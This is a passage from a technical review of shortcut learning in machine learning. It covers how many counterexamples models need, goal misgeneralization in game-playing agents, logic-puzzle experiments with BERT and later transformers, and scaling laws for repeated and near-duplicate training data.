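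The same models did not improve on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut is to answer yes if both questions contain the same words. The training set had 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs, or about 1 in 1,470. On a test set of exceptions, the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, and the network without pretraining scored 41%. The scarcity of counterexamples was only part of the difficulty. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each of the two challenge sets, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on the paraphrase set, where sentences are longer and swapping two words can change the meaning. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard they are to tell from ordinary examples.

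### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues varied both the counterexample rate and the amount of pretraining in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, with three models for each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

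Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on 20 classification tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fitted the training sentences. For example, the sentences labelled "yes" might be the only ones whose main verb ended in "-ing" and also the only ones that contained "the". Each training set had about 10,000 sentences. In some runs, they replaced 10, 30 or 100 of these (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences on which the surface rule gave the wrong answer. The test sentences came from different templates, and the two rules disagreed on every test sentence.

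| Words of pretraining text | Counterexample rate at which the grammatical rule began to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way at 0% |

The rates cover all 20 tasks together, but results varied a good deal between tasks. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they had a strong bias toward a rule based on capital letters. RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples to switch from that rule to one based on whether the sentence had an irregular past-tense verb, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

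In control tasks, where only the grammatical rule fitted the training sentences, most models learned it almost perfectly, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the four grammatical features. Most of the models therefore preferred the surface rule even though they could represent the grammatical feature. Models needed far more pretraining to prefer the grammatical rule than to be able to use it.

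The pretraining results complicate the claim about more data of the same kind. The four smaller pretraining sets were samples of different sizes from the same collection, and models pretrained on larger samples were more likely to choose the intended rule when fine-tuned on a separate, ambiguous dataset. Warstadt and colleagues did not test whether adding more ambiguous sentences to the fine-tuning data would also help. They also used smaller models for the smaller pretraining sets, so model size may also have contributed to the trend. And because the size of the fine-tuning sets stayed fixed, the experiment does not show whether 100 counterexamples among a million sentences would work as well as 100 among 10,000.

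### Moving the coin

In reinforcement learning, the shortcut can be a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent played well, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but this variety did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right".

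The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of levels were changed, about 2,000 of 100,000, and changing more levels helped further.

The true counterexample rate was probably below 2%, because an agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that an agent trained only with the coin at the end still collected it in 59.13% of levels where it was elsewhere, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. If the levels in the earlier study were similar, only about half of the changed ones contradicted the shortcut, so the true rate was nearer 1%.

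*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then succeeded with coins anywhere in the level, so the counterexamples did not have to cover every coin position.

Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a second game, where they trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. At first the cheese was always in the top right corner, and then they placed it randomly within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In most of these mazes the cheese wasn't exactly in the corner, but going there still brought the agent close to it. Even frequent counterexamples may do little if an agent is penalized very little for following the shortcut when it is wrong.

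Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general result about such agents. Let p be the share of training levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can cost reward, and scale rewards so that each level's total lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on a share p of the levels, so its average reward is within p of the best possible. If training stops within ε of the best average and p is at most ε, it can stop at such an agent. This condition does not depend on the number of levels, so more levels from the same distribution would help only by bringing training closer to the optimum. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not estimate how often it happens.

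One remedy is to change the training distribution as the agent learns. A separate procedure looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best reward available on a level and the reward the agent gets. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so the procedure selects more of them without anyone having to identify the shortcut beforehand. In grid-world experiments, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random levels, though the method sometimes failed. It also needs a supply of levels on which the intended goal and the wrong goal conflict, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

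### Newer language models

No published study appears to measure the rate of counterexamples at which a current large language model stops relying on a shortcut. Some recent experiments vary the strength of a shortcut but don't locate a threshold. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training sets in which either 10% or 90% of the data contains a misleading pattern, such as a link between correct answers and the presence of a date. These two rates are too far apart to show where a model would switch rules.

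*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on facts about individuals. Stronger spurious correlations made the models worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions about unfamiliar people. Larger models were no more robust, but all were small by current standards.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a much smaller model (3.2 million parameters) on 2,000 examples per task. They labelled 70% of the examples by the shortcut and 30% by the intended rule. The two rules often give the same label, so fewer than 30% of the examples were counterexamples to the shortcut, and some of the labels in the other 70% were wrong. With labels like these, a model that learned the intended rule perfectly would have a higher training loss than one that followed the shortcut. After ordinary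 training, the model got only 19.4% of the test problems right when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

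## What experiments on logic puzzles show

Logic puzzles avoid many of the complications of photographs and everyday text. The intended rule is exact, and a program can generate and solve as many puzzles as needed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used them in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* to test whether a network with near-perfect scores on the kind of data it was trained on had learned to reason.

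### The puzzles

Each puzzle in their format, SimpleLogic, has some facts about a person called Alice, some if-then rules, and a query. A small one might be:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rules: If kind, then quiet. If quiet and tired, then sad. If brave, then sad.
- Query: Is Alice sad?

Forward chaining solves any such puzzle. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it proves the query or finds nothing new. The first round gives "quiet", because Alice is kind. The second gives "sad", because she is quiet and tired, so the answer is true. The puzzle's depth is 2, the number of steps in the shortest proof. If the query were "brave", the answer would be false, because anything the facts and rules don't prove counts as false. For false queries, depth is how far one has to search before every possible proof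 fails.

Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. Depth ranges from 0 to 6. The adjectives are chosen at random, so their ordinary meanings don't help solve the puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, the type of language model they trained, can represent forward chaining. They did this by working out suitable parameters by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer carries out one round of deduction. Within a layer, the attention mechanism looks up whether each condition of a rule has been proved. It returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if so and between 0 and 0.2 if not. The next part of the layer adds the values for a rule's three conditions to get S (shorter rules have dummy conditions that are always true) and computes

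10 × [max(0, S − 2.3) − max(0, S − 2.4)].

S is at least 2.4 if all three conditions hold and at most 2.2 otherwise, so the result is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic puzzle that takes up to n − 2 steps. When the researchers built the 12-layer version, it solved every puzzle of depth 10 or less. A failure on puzzles of depth 6 therefore can't be due to a lack of capacity, although the proof doesn't show that training would find these parameters.

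### Two samplers for the same puzzles

Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers that vary the size of the puzzles. Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would give a poor training set, since over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

The Rule-Priority sampler picks how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out the answer by forward chaining. The Label-Priority sampler first marks each adjective as true or false at random, then adds facts and rules that agree with those marks. Both samplers can produce every puzzle in the format, but with different probabilities.

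They drew 80,000 puzzles of each depth from each sampler, for a total of 560,000 per dataset, and split each dataset into training, validation and test sets. They then trained BERT to answer true or false without writing out any steps. The table shows its accuracy in per cent at four of the seven depths.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
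| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Each model did well on puzzles from the sampler it was trained on but failed on many of the other sampler's deeper puzzles. A model that had learned forward chaining would do well on puzzles from either sampler.

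The model's 69.2% at depth 6 is lower than it would have scored by always answering "false". *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) used the same collection of puzzles, and its results imply that about 76% of the Rule-Priority queries at that depth are false.

The last two rows show results for a natural remedy, training one model on puzzles from both samplers. That model did well on new puzzles from either one. Zhang and colleagues then changed the Label-Priority sampler slightly, so that it tended to produce puzzles with more alternative proofs, and the model's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%. They found no evidence that adding more samplers would eventually lead a model to reason, but they tried only this one combination.

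### Clues to the answer

The researchers attribute these failures to statistical features, properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer. Their main example is the number of rules. In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules had the answer "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore often guess the answer to a large puzzle by counting its rules.

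This correlation comes partly from the logic of the puzzles, not just from the sampler. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so queries in puzzles with more rules tend to be true more often. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in Label-Priority puzzles and under uniform sampling, though its exact form varied. They also found clues to the answer in the number of facts and in what they call the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per rule when each fact counts as a rule with one adjective. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a high branching factor makes "true" less likely.

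Such clues can favor opposite answers under different samplers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, a 2026 study by Enrico Vompa and Tanel Tammet, measured them in new versions of both datasets. The ratio of rules to facts correlated with the answer "true" at 0.437 in the Label-Priority data but at −0.139 in the Rule-Priority data. A model that learned from the first dataset to rely on this ratio would be misled by it in the second.

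To test whether BERT was using the number of rules to predict answers, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data, in which half the answers were true and half false for each number of rules up to 80. They kept the dataset's size and its mix of rule counts the same, which meant generating 5.6 million puzzles and discarding nine in ten. At depth 6, the model trained on the original data scored 95.5% on original puzzles but 88.3% on balanced ones.

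They took the drop as proof that the model was counting rules, but part of it may have occurred because the balanced puzzles are somewhat harder. The model trained on balanced data also did worse on them (94.4%) than on the original puzzles (97.0%). The Label-Priority test provides better evidence. Balancing the training data raised accuracy on that test at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, and from 50.0% to 57.2% when Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment. Removing the rule-count clue helped in both experiments but left most of the gap.

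Balancing several features at once by discarding puzzles quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share P of the puzzles with some combination of features have the answer "true", where P is above one half. Keeping N of these puzzles with equal numbers of true and false answers takes N/2 false ones. Since only a share 1 − P are false, one has to generate

N / [2(1 − P)]

puzzles with that combination. Among Rule-Priority puzzles with 15 facts, P is 0.908, so this is about 5.5 times N. If the branching factor is also between 2.65 and 2.75, P rises to 0.975 and the multiple to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, P is 0.991 and the multiple is 55.6. These are minimum costs, because other combinations may be even more one-sided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is infeasible, especially as some may be too complex for anyone to identify.

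The calculation applies to generating puzzles at random and discarding the surplus, but one can also change how the puzzles are made. *RobustLR* (2022), a test of logical reasoning, uses a modified Label-Priority sampler. Its puzzles include negation, which lets the sampler directly control how many answers are true or false. Vompa and Tammet later altered finished puzzles so that their answers changed while their statistics stayed almost the same.

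### Would more puzzles have helped?

Zhang and colleagues did not vary the sample size. Each of their single-sampler datasets had 560,000 puzzles, including the balanced one, which they selected from 5.6 million. Their experiments therefore show that the models failed at that size, but not whether more puzzles from the same sampler would have reduced the failures.

Both samplers can produce every puzzle, so any rule that gives a wrong answer to a Label-Priority puzzle will sometimes give a wrong answer under Rule-Priority too. The argument from agreeing rules therefore doesn't settle the question. The Rule-Priority model got 4.5% of new depth-6 puzzles from its own sampler wrong. A larger training set would have contained more counterexamples to wrong rules, though the model might have memorised them.

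The replication by Enström and colleagues allows a rough comparison of dataset sizes. They describe 840,000 puzzles split equally into three datasets of 280,000, each half the size reported in the original study. Averaged over all depths, the model trained on Rule-Priority data scored 84.7% on Label-Priority puzzles in the replication and 88.2% in the original. The model trained on Label-Priority data scored 75.0% on Rule-Priority puzzles in the replication and 66.5% in the original. These differences don't show a consistent effect of size, and some of them may come from hardware or chance.

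The amount of data matters in a related task. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small language models to combine two, three or four facts without writing out the steps. The models could learn to do this, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts. A model that fails to reason without writing out the steps after training on a fixed dataset may therefore just have had too little data. The finding doesn't show whether a model that does well on one sampler's puzzles would also do well on another's.

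### Training on proofs

Enström and colleagues kept the puzzles the same and gave the models more information about how to solve them. They used BART, a language model about the same size as BERT that can also generate text. One version learned to write an entire proof followed by the answer.

A second version learned to produce only the next step. Given the current facts and rules, it had to name a rule that could be applied, or answer "true" or "false" if the proof was finished. A conventional program then checked the rule. If the rule could be applied, the program added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated puzzle to the model. If not, the model had to try again.

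The table compares average accuracy across all depths, in per cent.

| Training → test data | BERT, answer only | BART, whole proof | BART, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority → Rule-Priority | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rule-Priority → Label-Priority | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| Label-Priority → Label-Priority | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Label-Priority → Rule-Priority | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

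The single-step system did almost perfectly on both kinds of puzzle after training on only one. A likely reason is that it has to choose which rule to apply at each step, and the number of rules doesn't help with that, though it does help predict whether a query is true. In every test, over 99% of the system's proofs had no invalid or missing steps. Many of the remaining errors came from BART's earlier training on ordinary text. For instance, it sometimes replaced "fearless" with "courageous", which is reasonable in English but breaks a proof.

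Training on whole proofs didn't have this effect. The model trained on Label-Priority proofs scored 76.5% on Rule-Priority puzzles at depth 6, but it did so by nearly always answering "false", and it recognised only 3% of the true queries. The correct answer is more often "false" at greater depths, and the model had apparently learned to use depth as a clue.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on single steps. Splitting the proofs produced nearly four million training examples, and Enström and colleagues acknowledge that this extra data probably contributed to the improvement. The intermediate puzzles also showed the model new combinations of facts, and the conventional program carried out part of the reasoning. The proofs differed too, since the single-step model learned to work forwards from the facts, while the whole-proof model learned to work backwards from the query.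 The whole-proof model also did badly on puzzles from the sampler used to train it, so shortcuts can't explain all of its poor results elsewhere.

### Puzzles with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet studied models that do all the reasoning themselves, varying the data, the training signal and the architecture. They trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority puzzles and tested them on Label-Priority ones.

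First, they removed a clue like the one the whole-proof model had used. Their training data contained 50,000 true and 50,000 false puzzles at each depth, so depth alone didn't reveal the answer. They also redefined depth for false queries as the number of rounds of forward chaining until no new facts appeared. Under the earlier definition, false puzzles tended to run out of new facts sooner, which gave the models another clue.

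Next, they paired each puzzle with an altered copy that had the opposite answer. In the puzzle about Alice, replacing "If quiet and tired, then sad" with "If quiet and brave, then sad" would keep the numbers of facts, rules and conditions the same, but the facts would no longer prove that Alice is sad. Larger puzzles often contain several proofs, so the program removes rules or facts until no proof remains, usually replacing each one it removes. To make a false query true, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

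These pairs make it harder to answer by counting. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Let Δ be the difference between the two puzzles' counts. To separate their scores by at least ε, the vector of weights w must satisfy

‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δ‖.

The closer the counts are, the larger the weights have to be, and ordinary training methods discourage large weights. If the counts are identical, no weights can separate the puzzles.

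In the original Rule-Priority puzzles, the number of rules had a correlation of 0.277 with the answer "true". In the altered copies the correlation was −0.247, because the answers had flipped but the number of rules had barely changed. Combining the two sets reduced it to 0.019. Other clues remained more strongly correlated with the answer. For example, the correlation for the number of rules that conclude the query fell from 0.486 to 0.131. Vompa and Tammet warn that a model might learn to tell the altered puzzles from the originals and then use the number of rules in opposite ways for the two sets.

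### What the pairs added

The researchers combined the pairs with three other changes. The first was joint training, in which the model learned to answer directly and to write a step-by-step solution (a chain of thought), using the same parameters for both. It had no access to the written solution when answering directly. The second change let the model use the whole puzzle when processing each part, whereas many language models use only the preceding text. The third added feed-forward layers, which made no consistent difference.

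They trained all 16 combinations. The table shows how five of them, without feed-forward layers, scored on Label-Priority puzzles at the depths used in training.

| Changes to training on Rule-Priority puzzles | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 81.1 |
| Pairs | 58.2 | 94.5 |
| Joint training | 66.3 | 90.4 |
| Joint training and full view | 81.0 | 94.2 |
| Joint training, full view and pairs | 85.7 | 97.4 |

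Across all 16 combinations, joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points, and the full view of the puzzle raised it by 8.4. The pairs added 7.1 points with joint training but made almost no difference without it (−0.6 points).

Without joint training, the pairs also reduced accuracy on the Rule-Priority puzzles themselves by an average of 27.5 points. In the simplest case, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, little better than guessing, so removing the clues a model uses as a shortcut does not ensure that it can find the intended rule. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these models had relied on the clues to lower their loss and had nothing else to learn from once the clues were gone.

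Because the altered copies doubled the training set, Vompa and Tammet ran another experiment to separate the effect of the pairs from that of the extra data. All the models had joint training and a full view of the puzzle, and the researchers trained each version three times. Without pairs, direct answers to Label-Priority puzzles were 76.9% accurate on average. With pairs but the same total number of examples, accuracy was 85.1%, and doubling the number of paired examples raised it only to 85.2%. The gain of 8.2 points varied a good deal between runs, so three runs don't establish its size. On puzzles deeper than those in training, accuracy rose more consistently, from 54.5% to 61.9%.

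More paired data improved step-by-step answers. On puzzles of the depths used in training, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.7% with the same number of examples, and to 96.4% with twice as many. The experiment did not include a model trained on twice as many unaltered puzzles, which would have directly tested the effect of more data of the same kind.

Longer training made little difference to the accuracy of direct answers, which was 85.7% after 15 passes through the data, 84.0% after 30 and 87.2% after 60. When the researchers continued training with reinforcement learning on Rule-Priority puzzles, one method left accuracy on other distributions about the same, and another lowered it on deeper puzzles.

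### Deeper networks and written steps

Networks with more layers did considerably better on the same training data. On Label-Priority puzzles of the depths used in training, answers given without written steps were 85.7% accurate with 8 layers, 96.6% with 16 and 99.3% with 24. With 48 layers, they were within one percentage point of step-by-step answers at each of those depths. A 128-layer network reached 100.0%, but on puzzles of depth 7 to 12 it scored 93.2% without written steps and 98.3% with them.

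The extra layers helped only with joint training. Without it, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6%. All these networks trained on the opposite-answer pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether depth and joint training would be enough without those pairs.

Reusing layers also helped. Vompa and Tammet compared a network of eight different layers with one that applied a single layer eight times, much as forward chaining applies the same procedure in every round. With feed-forward layers included, the network that reused its layer reached 95.9% accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles, compared with 89.1% for the network with eight different layers. The network that reused its layer has far fewer parameters, so its advantage can't come from greater size.

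Writing out the steps also helps general-purpose models a lot. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on the same kinds of puzzle, giving each model one example and no further training. When asked for only an answer, the models did no better than chance on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 2 or more. When asked to write out the steps, Qwen 3 scored above 90% on puzzles from both samplers. So the failures Zhang and colleagues found in BERT don't show that language models in general can't solve these puzzles.

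The successful models in these experiments learned from only one sampler. Rule-Priority puzzles were varied enough for a model with suitable training and architecture to learn a method that also worked on Label-Priority puzzles. BERT, which learned from answers alone, did not learn such a method even when a second sampler was added. Opposite-answer pairs are a more targeted kind of variety, since they change the answer while leaving the obvious clues almost unchanged. But at the training depths, they improved direct answers only when the model also learned from step-by-step solutions.

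## What scaling laws say about more of the same data

Scaling-law studies vary the amount of data directly, which most of the logic-puzzle experiments do not. Most of these studies measure loss on ordinary text without testing for shortcuts, but they indicate when extra data stops helping.

### The standard formula

The most widely used scaling law is the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a 2022 language model. For a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens, it predicts a loss of

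L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Researchers estimate the five constants by training many small models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss that no model can remove, because the next word in a text is rarely certain. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

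The third term, the data term, shrinks slowly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits a related formula whose data exponent is 0.125 for very large models. At that exponent, doubling the data reduces the data term by about 8%, and halving the term would take 256 times as much data. The 256-fold figure is an extrapolation, since the paper's datasets ranged only from 100 to 400 million tokens. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly diminishing returns in a tiny model trained on news articles, which reached roughly 90% of its full-data accuracy with about 30% of the data.

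The formula predicts the average loss on held-out text from the training distribution, and a shortcut can also lower that loss. If that text contains no counterexamples to the shortcut, a model that uses the shortcut and one that uses the intended rule could have identical scaling curves.

Rare counterexamples would hardly show up in the curve either. In the earlier calculation, with one counterexample in 10,000, relying on the shortcut raised the average loss by only about 0.001. The best of the four formulas that Xu and colleagues compared had a typical error of 0.008, and the Chinchilla formula's was 0.027. The comparison is rough, because the 0.001 applies to a task with two possible answers and the errors apply to predicting tokens. But problems of one kind make up only a small part of ordinary text, so the shortcut's effect on the average would be even smaller. A model's loss can therefore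 follow a scaling law closely even if the model hasn't learned the intended rule.

### From one loss to another

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Some came from public models, and the researchers trained others themselves, with about 420 million parameters, using two quite different architectures (Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model) and three collections of text. The tests included HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a passage continues, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. On these tests, the researchers measured the model's loss on the right answer.

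For each training set, the two losses approximately followed a curve:

L_test ≈ c × (L_text − E_text)^k + E_test.

L_text is the loss on held-out text, and c and k are fitted constants. E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model trained on that data can reach on the two datasets.

More tokens from the same source moved a model down its curve, lowering its loss on the test questions as well. This counts against the general claim that more of the same data helps only on the training distribution. But once L_text has fallen to E_text, the test loss is E_test, and more data from that source cannot reduce it further. The researchers estimated these lower limits from fitted curves, since none of the models had reached them.

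Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) usually had a minor effect, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost none. The table compares two Llama models of the same size after about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a more general web collection, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

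| Training text | Average loss on held-out text | HellaSwag loss | PIQA loss | MMLU loss | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu had the same average loss on held-out text from five collections, but the FineWeb-Edu model had a much lower average loss on benchmarks. Over 80% of that difference came from MMLU. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA.

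These collections differ in topic, quality and format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite more specific evidence from models trained on images and captions. In the studies they review, most changes to training made no difference to performance on data from other distributions, and only more diverse data improved it significantly.

A lower test loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. One of the Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, even though its loss on them fell along the predicted curve. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that a model's overall loss does not directly track its performance on particular tasks.

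The small effect of architecture also seems to conflict with the logic-puzzle results, where extra layers and a full view of the puzzle greatly improved accuracy on the other sampler's puzzles. The studies measured different things, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined only standard architectures and training methods. They mention earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

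### Repeating the same text

An exact repeat is the extreme case of more data of the same kind, because it adds neither a new meaning nor a new wording. The Chinchilla law treats every token as new. Muennighoff and colleagues adjusted it in 2023 by replacing D with an effective amount of data. For a model that makes M passes over U unique tokens, this amount is

D_eff = U × [1 + c(1 − e^(−(M − 1)/c))],

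where c is a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text, but the effective amount can never exceed U(1 + c).

Under this law, further repeats eventually become useless, though the effective amount of data never falls. Lovelace and colleagues found that repeats can do harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. With enough repeats, the loss on held-out text went up. The simplest of their three laws adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

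L = E + A/N^α + B/(UM)^β + P(M − 1)N/U.

Each extra pass reduces the third term as if the text were new, but it also increases the last term, which represents overfitting. P is a fitted constant. For a given model and dataset, the two effects balance when

M = [βB × U^(1 − β) / (PN)]^(1/(1 + β)).

Training for more passes than this raises the loss. If β is below 1, as it usually is for language models, a larger set of unique text allows more passes. A larger model should make fewer passes.

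The researchers tested a more detailed version of the law by using it to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget. The model they chose with the Chinchilla law had 700 million parameters and trained for 10 passes over the data, reaching a perplexity of 20.4 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The model they chose with their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for 3 passes, reaching 17.7. Much of the harm from repeating data also depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, reduced the overfitting coefficient by about 70%.

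Larger models benefit more from new text. When Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the gain from using 400 million unique tokens instead of 100 million grew with model size. The Chinchilla formula cannot reproduce this because its data term does not depend on model size. Xu and colleagues also mention a study in which training on machine-written rephrasings of documents lowered the loss on web text. New wordings can therefore help even without new meanings. However, a lower loss on web text does not show that the rephrasings removed a shortcut.

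### Different documents with the same meaning

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask when two differently worded documents start to act as duplicates. They compare the documents' gradients, which give the direction in which training on each document would change the model's parameters. If the gradients point in the same direction, the second document mostly repeats the training signal of the first.

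The researchers took 1,000 educational web texts and made altered versions of each by translating it into Chinese, French and German, randomly replacing characters, deleting some of the words, or capitalising every other letter. They did not test paraphrases in the same language. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and its altered version were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts. These models were responding mainly to surface features, such as the language or the capital letters. In more capable models, the gradients for the two versions were consistently more similar than those for unrelated texts. The same change occurred during training, and it took fewer steps in larger models.

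In the second part of the study, the researchers looked for near-duplicates in about 192 million web documents from which exact and near-exact copies had already been removed. They used an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, which should be similar for documents with similar content. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour.

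Neighbouring documents get closer as a collection grows. If n documents were spread evenly over d dimensions, the average gap between neighbours would shrink in proportion to n^(−2/d). The measured gap followed a power law in the smaller samples but shrank much faster in samples of more than 10 million documents. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, the faster shrinkage began at about a tenth of the size. The synthetic result comes from one collection, and closeness in an embedding is only a proxy for having the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding model represents documents imperfectly.

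### The effective sample size

To estimate how much such duplicates matter, Kazdan and colleagues split a document's gradient into three parts. One is common to all documents, one is common to documents with the same meaning, and the rest depends on the wording and other details. After the first part is removed, r is the share of the remaining variation that comes from meaning. It ranges from 0 for a model that responds only to surface form to 1 for a model that responds only to meaning.

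Let K be the effective number of meanings, defined so that two randomly chosen documents have the same meaning with probability 1/K. If all meanings are equally common, K is simply how many there are. In general,

K = 1 / Σ w²,

where w is the probability of each meaning and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose two documents with the same meaning have gradients with a correlation of r, and documents with different meanings have uncorrelated gradients. If each gradient has variance σ², the average of n gradients has a variance of

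(σ²/n) × [1 + r(n − 1)/K].

With independent documents it would be σ²/n. The sample therefore provides as much training signal as a smaller number of independent documents:

n_eff = n / [1 + r(n − 1)/K].

As n grows, this approaches K/r. The table gives the result for one million equally common meanings and three illustrative values of r.

| Documents in the sample | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
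|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.91 million | 0.67 million | 0.53 million |
| 10 million | 5.0 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 100 million | 9.1 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| No limit | 10 million | 2 million | 1.1 million |

At r = 0.5, going from 10 million documents to 100 million raises the effective sample size by only about 0.3 million. Adding new meanings helps more. From the same starting point, doubling the number of documents raises the effective sample size from 1.7 million to 1.8 million, while doubling the number of meanings raises it to 2.9 million.

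If r is high, what a model learns from one wording carries over to others, so it needs fewer examples of each meaning. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily learn less when its effective sample size is smaller. The formula doesn't distinguish examples that support the intended rule from examples that merely fit the shortcut. Ten million addition problems containing "altogether" could cover a million different situations and still include no counterexample to the shortcut.

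Kazdan and colleagues tested the effect of repeated documents by training models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They sampled the training data with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million different documents, so some documents came up repeatedly. The smaller models performed about as expected even with a small pool, but the larger ones did increasingly worse than models trained on almost entirely unique text. A formula based on pool size and computing power predicted the losses with an average error of 0.77%. The error was 0.90% when the researchers estimated the pool size from the distances between embeddings, so one could apply the formula without knowing the true number of documents.

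These models were too small to recognise semantic duplicates, so the researchers used exact repeats and described them as a worst case. Two copies of a document have the same gradient in any model, so this effectively set r to 1 throughout. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether semantic duplicates become more harmful as models grow more sensitive to meaning. The larger models also trained on more documents, and therefore more repeats, and larger models overfit repeated text more easily. Either could explain why they did worse.

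### The case for a broad source

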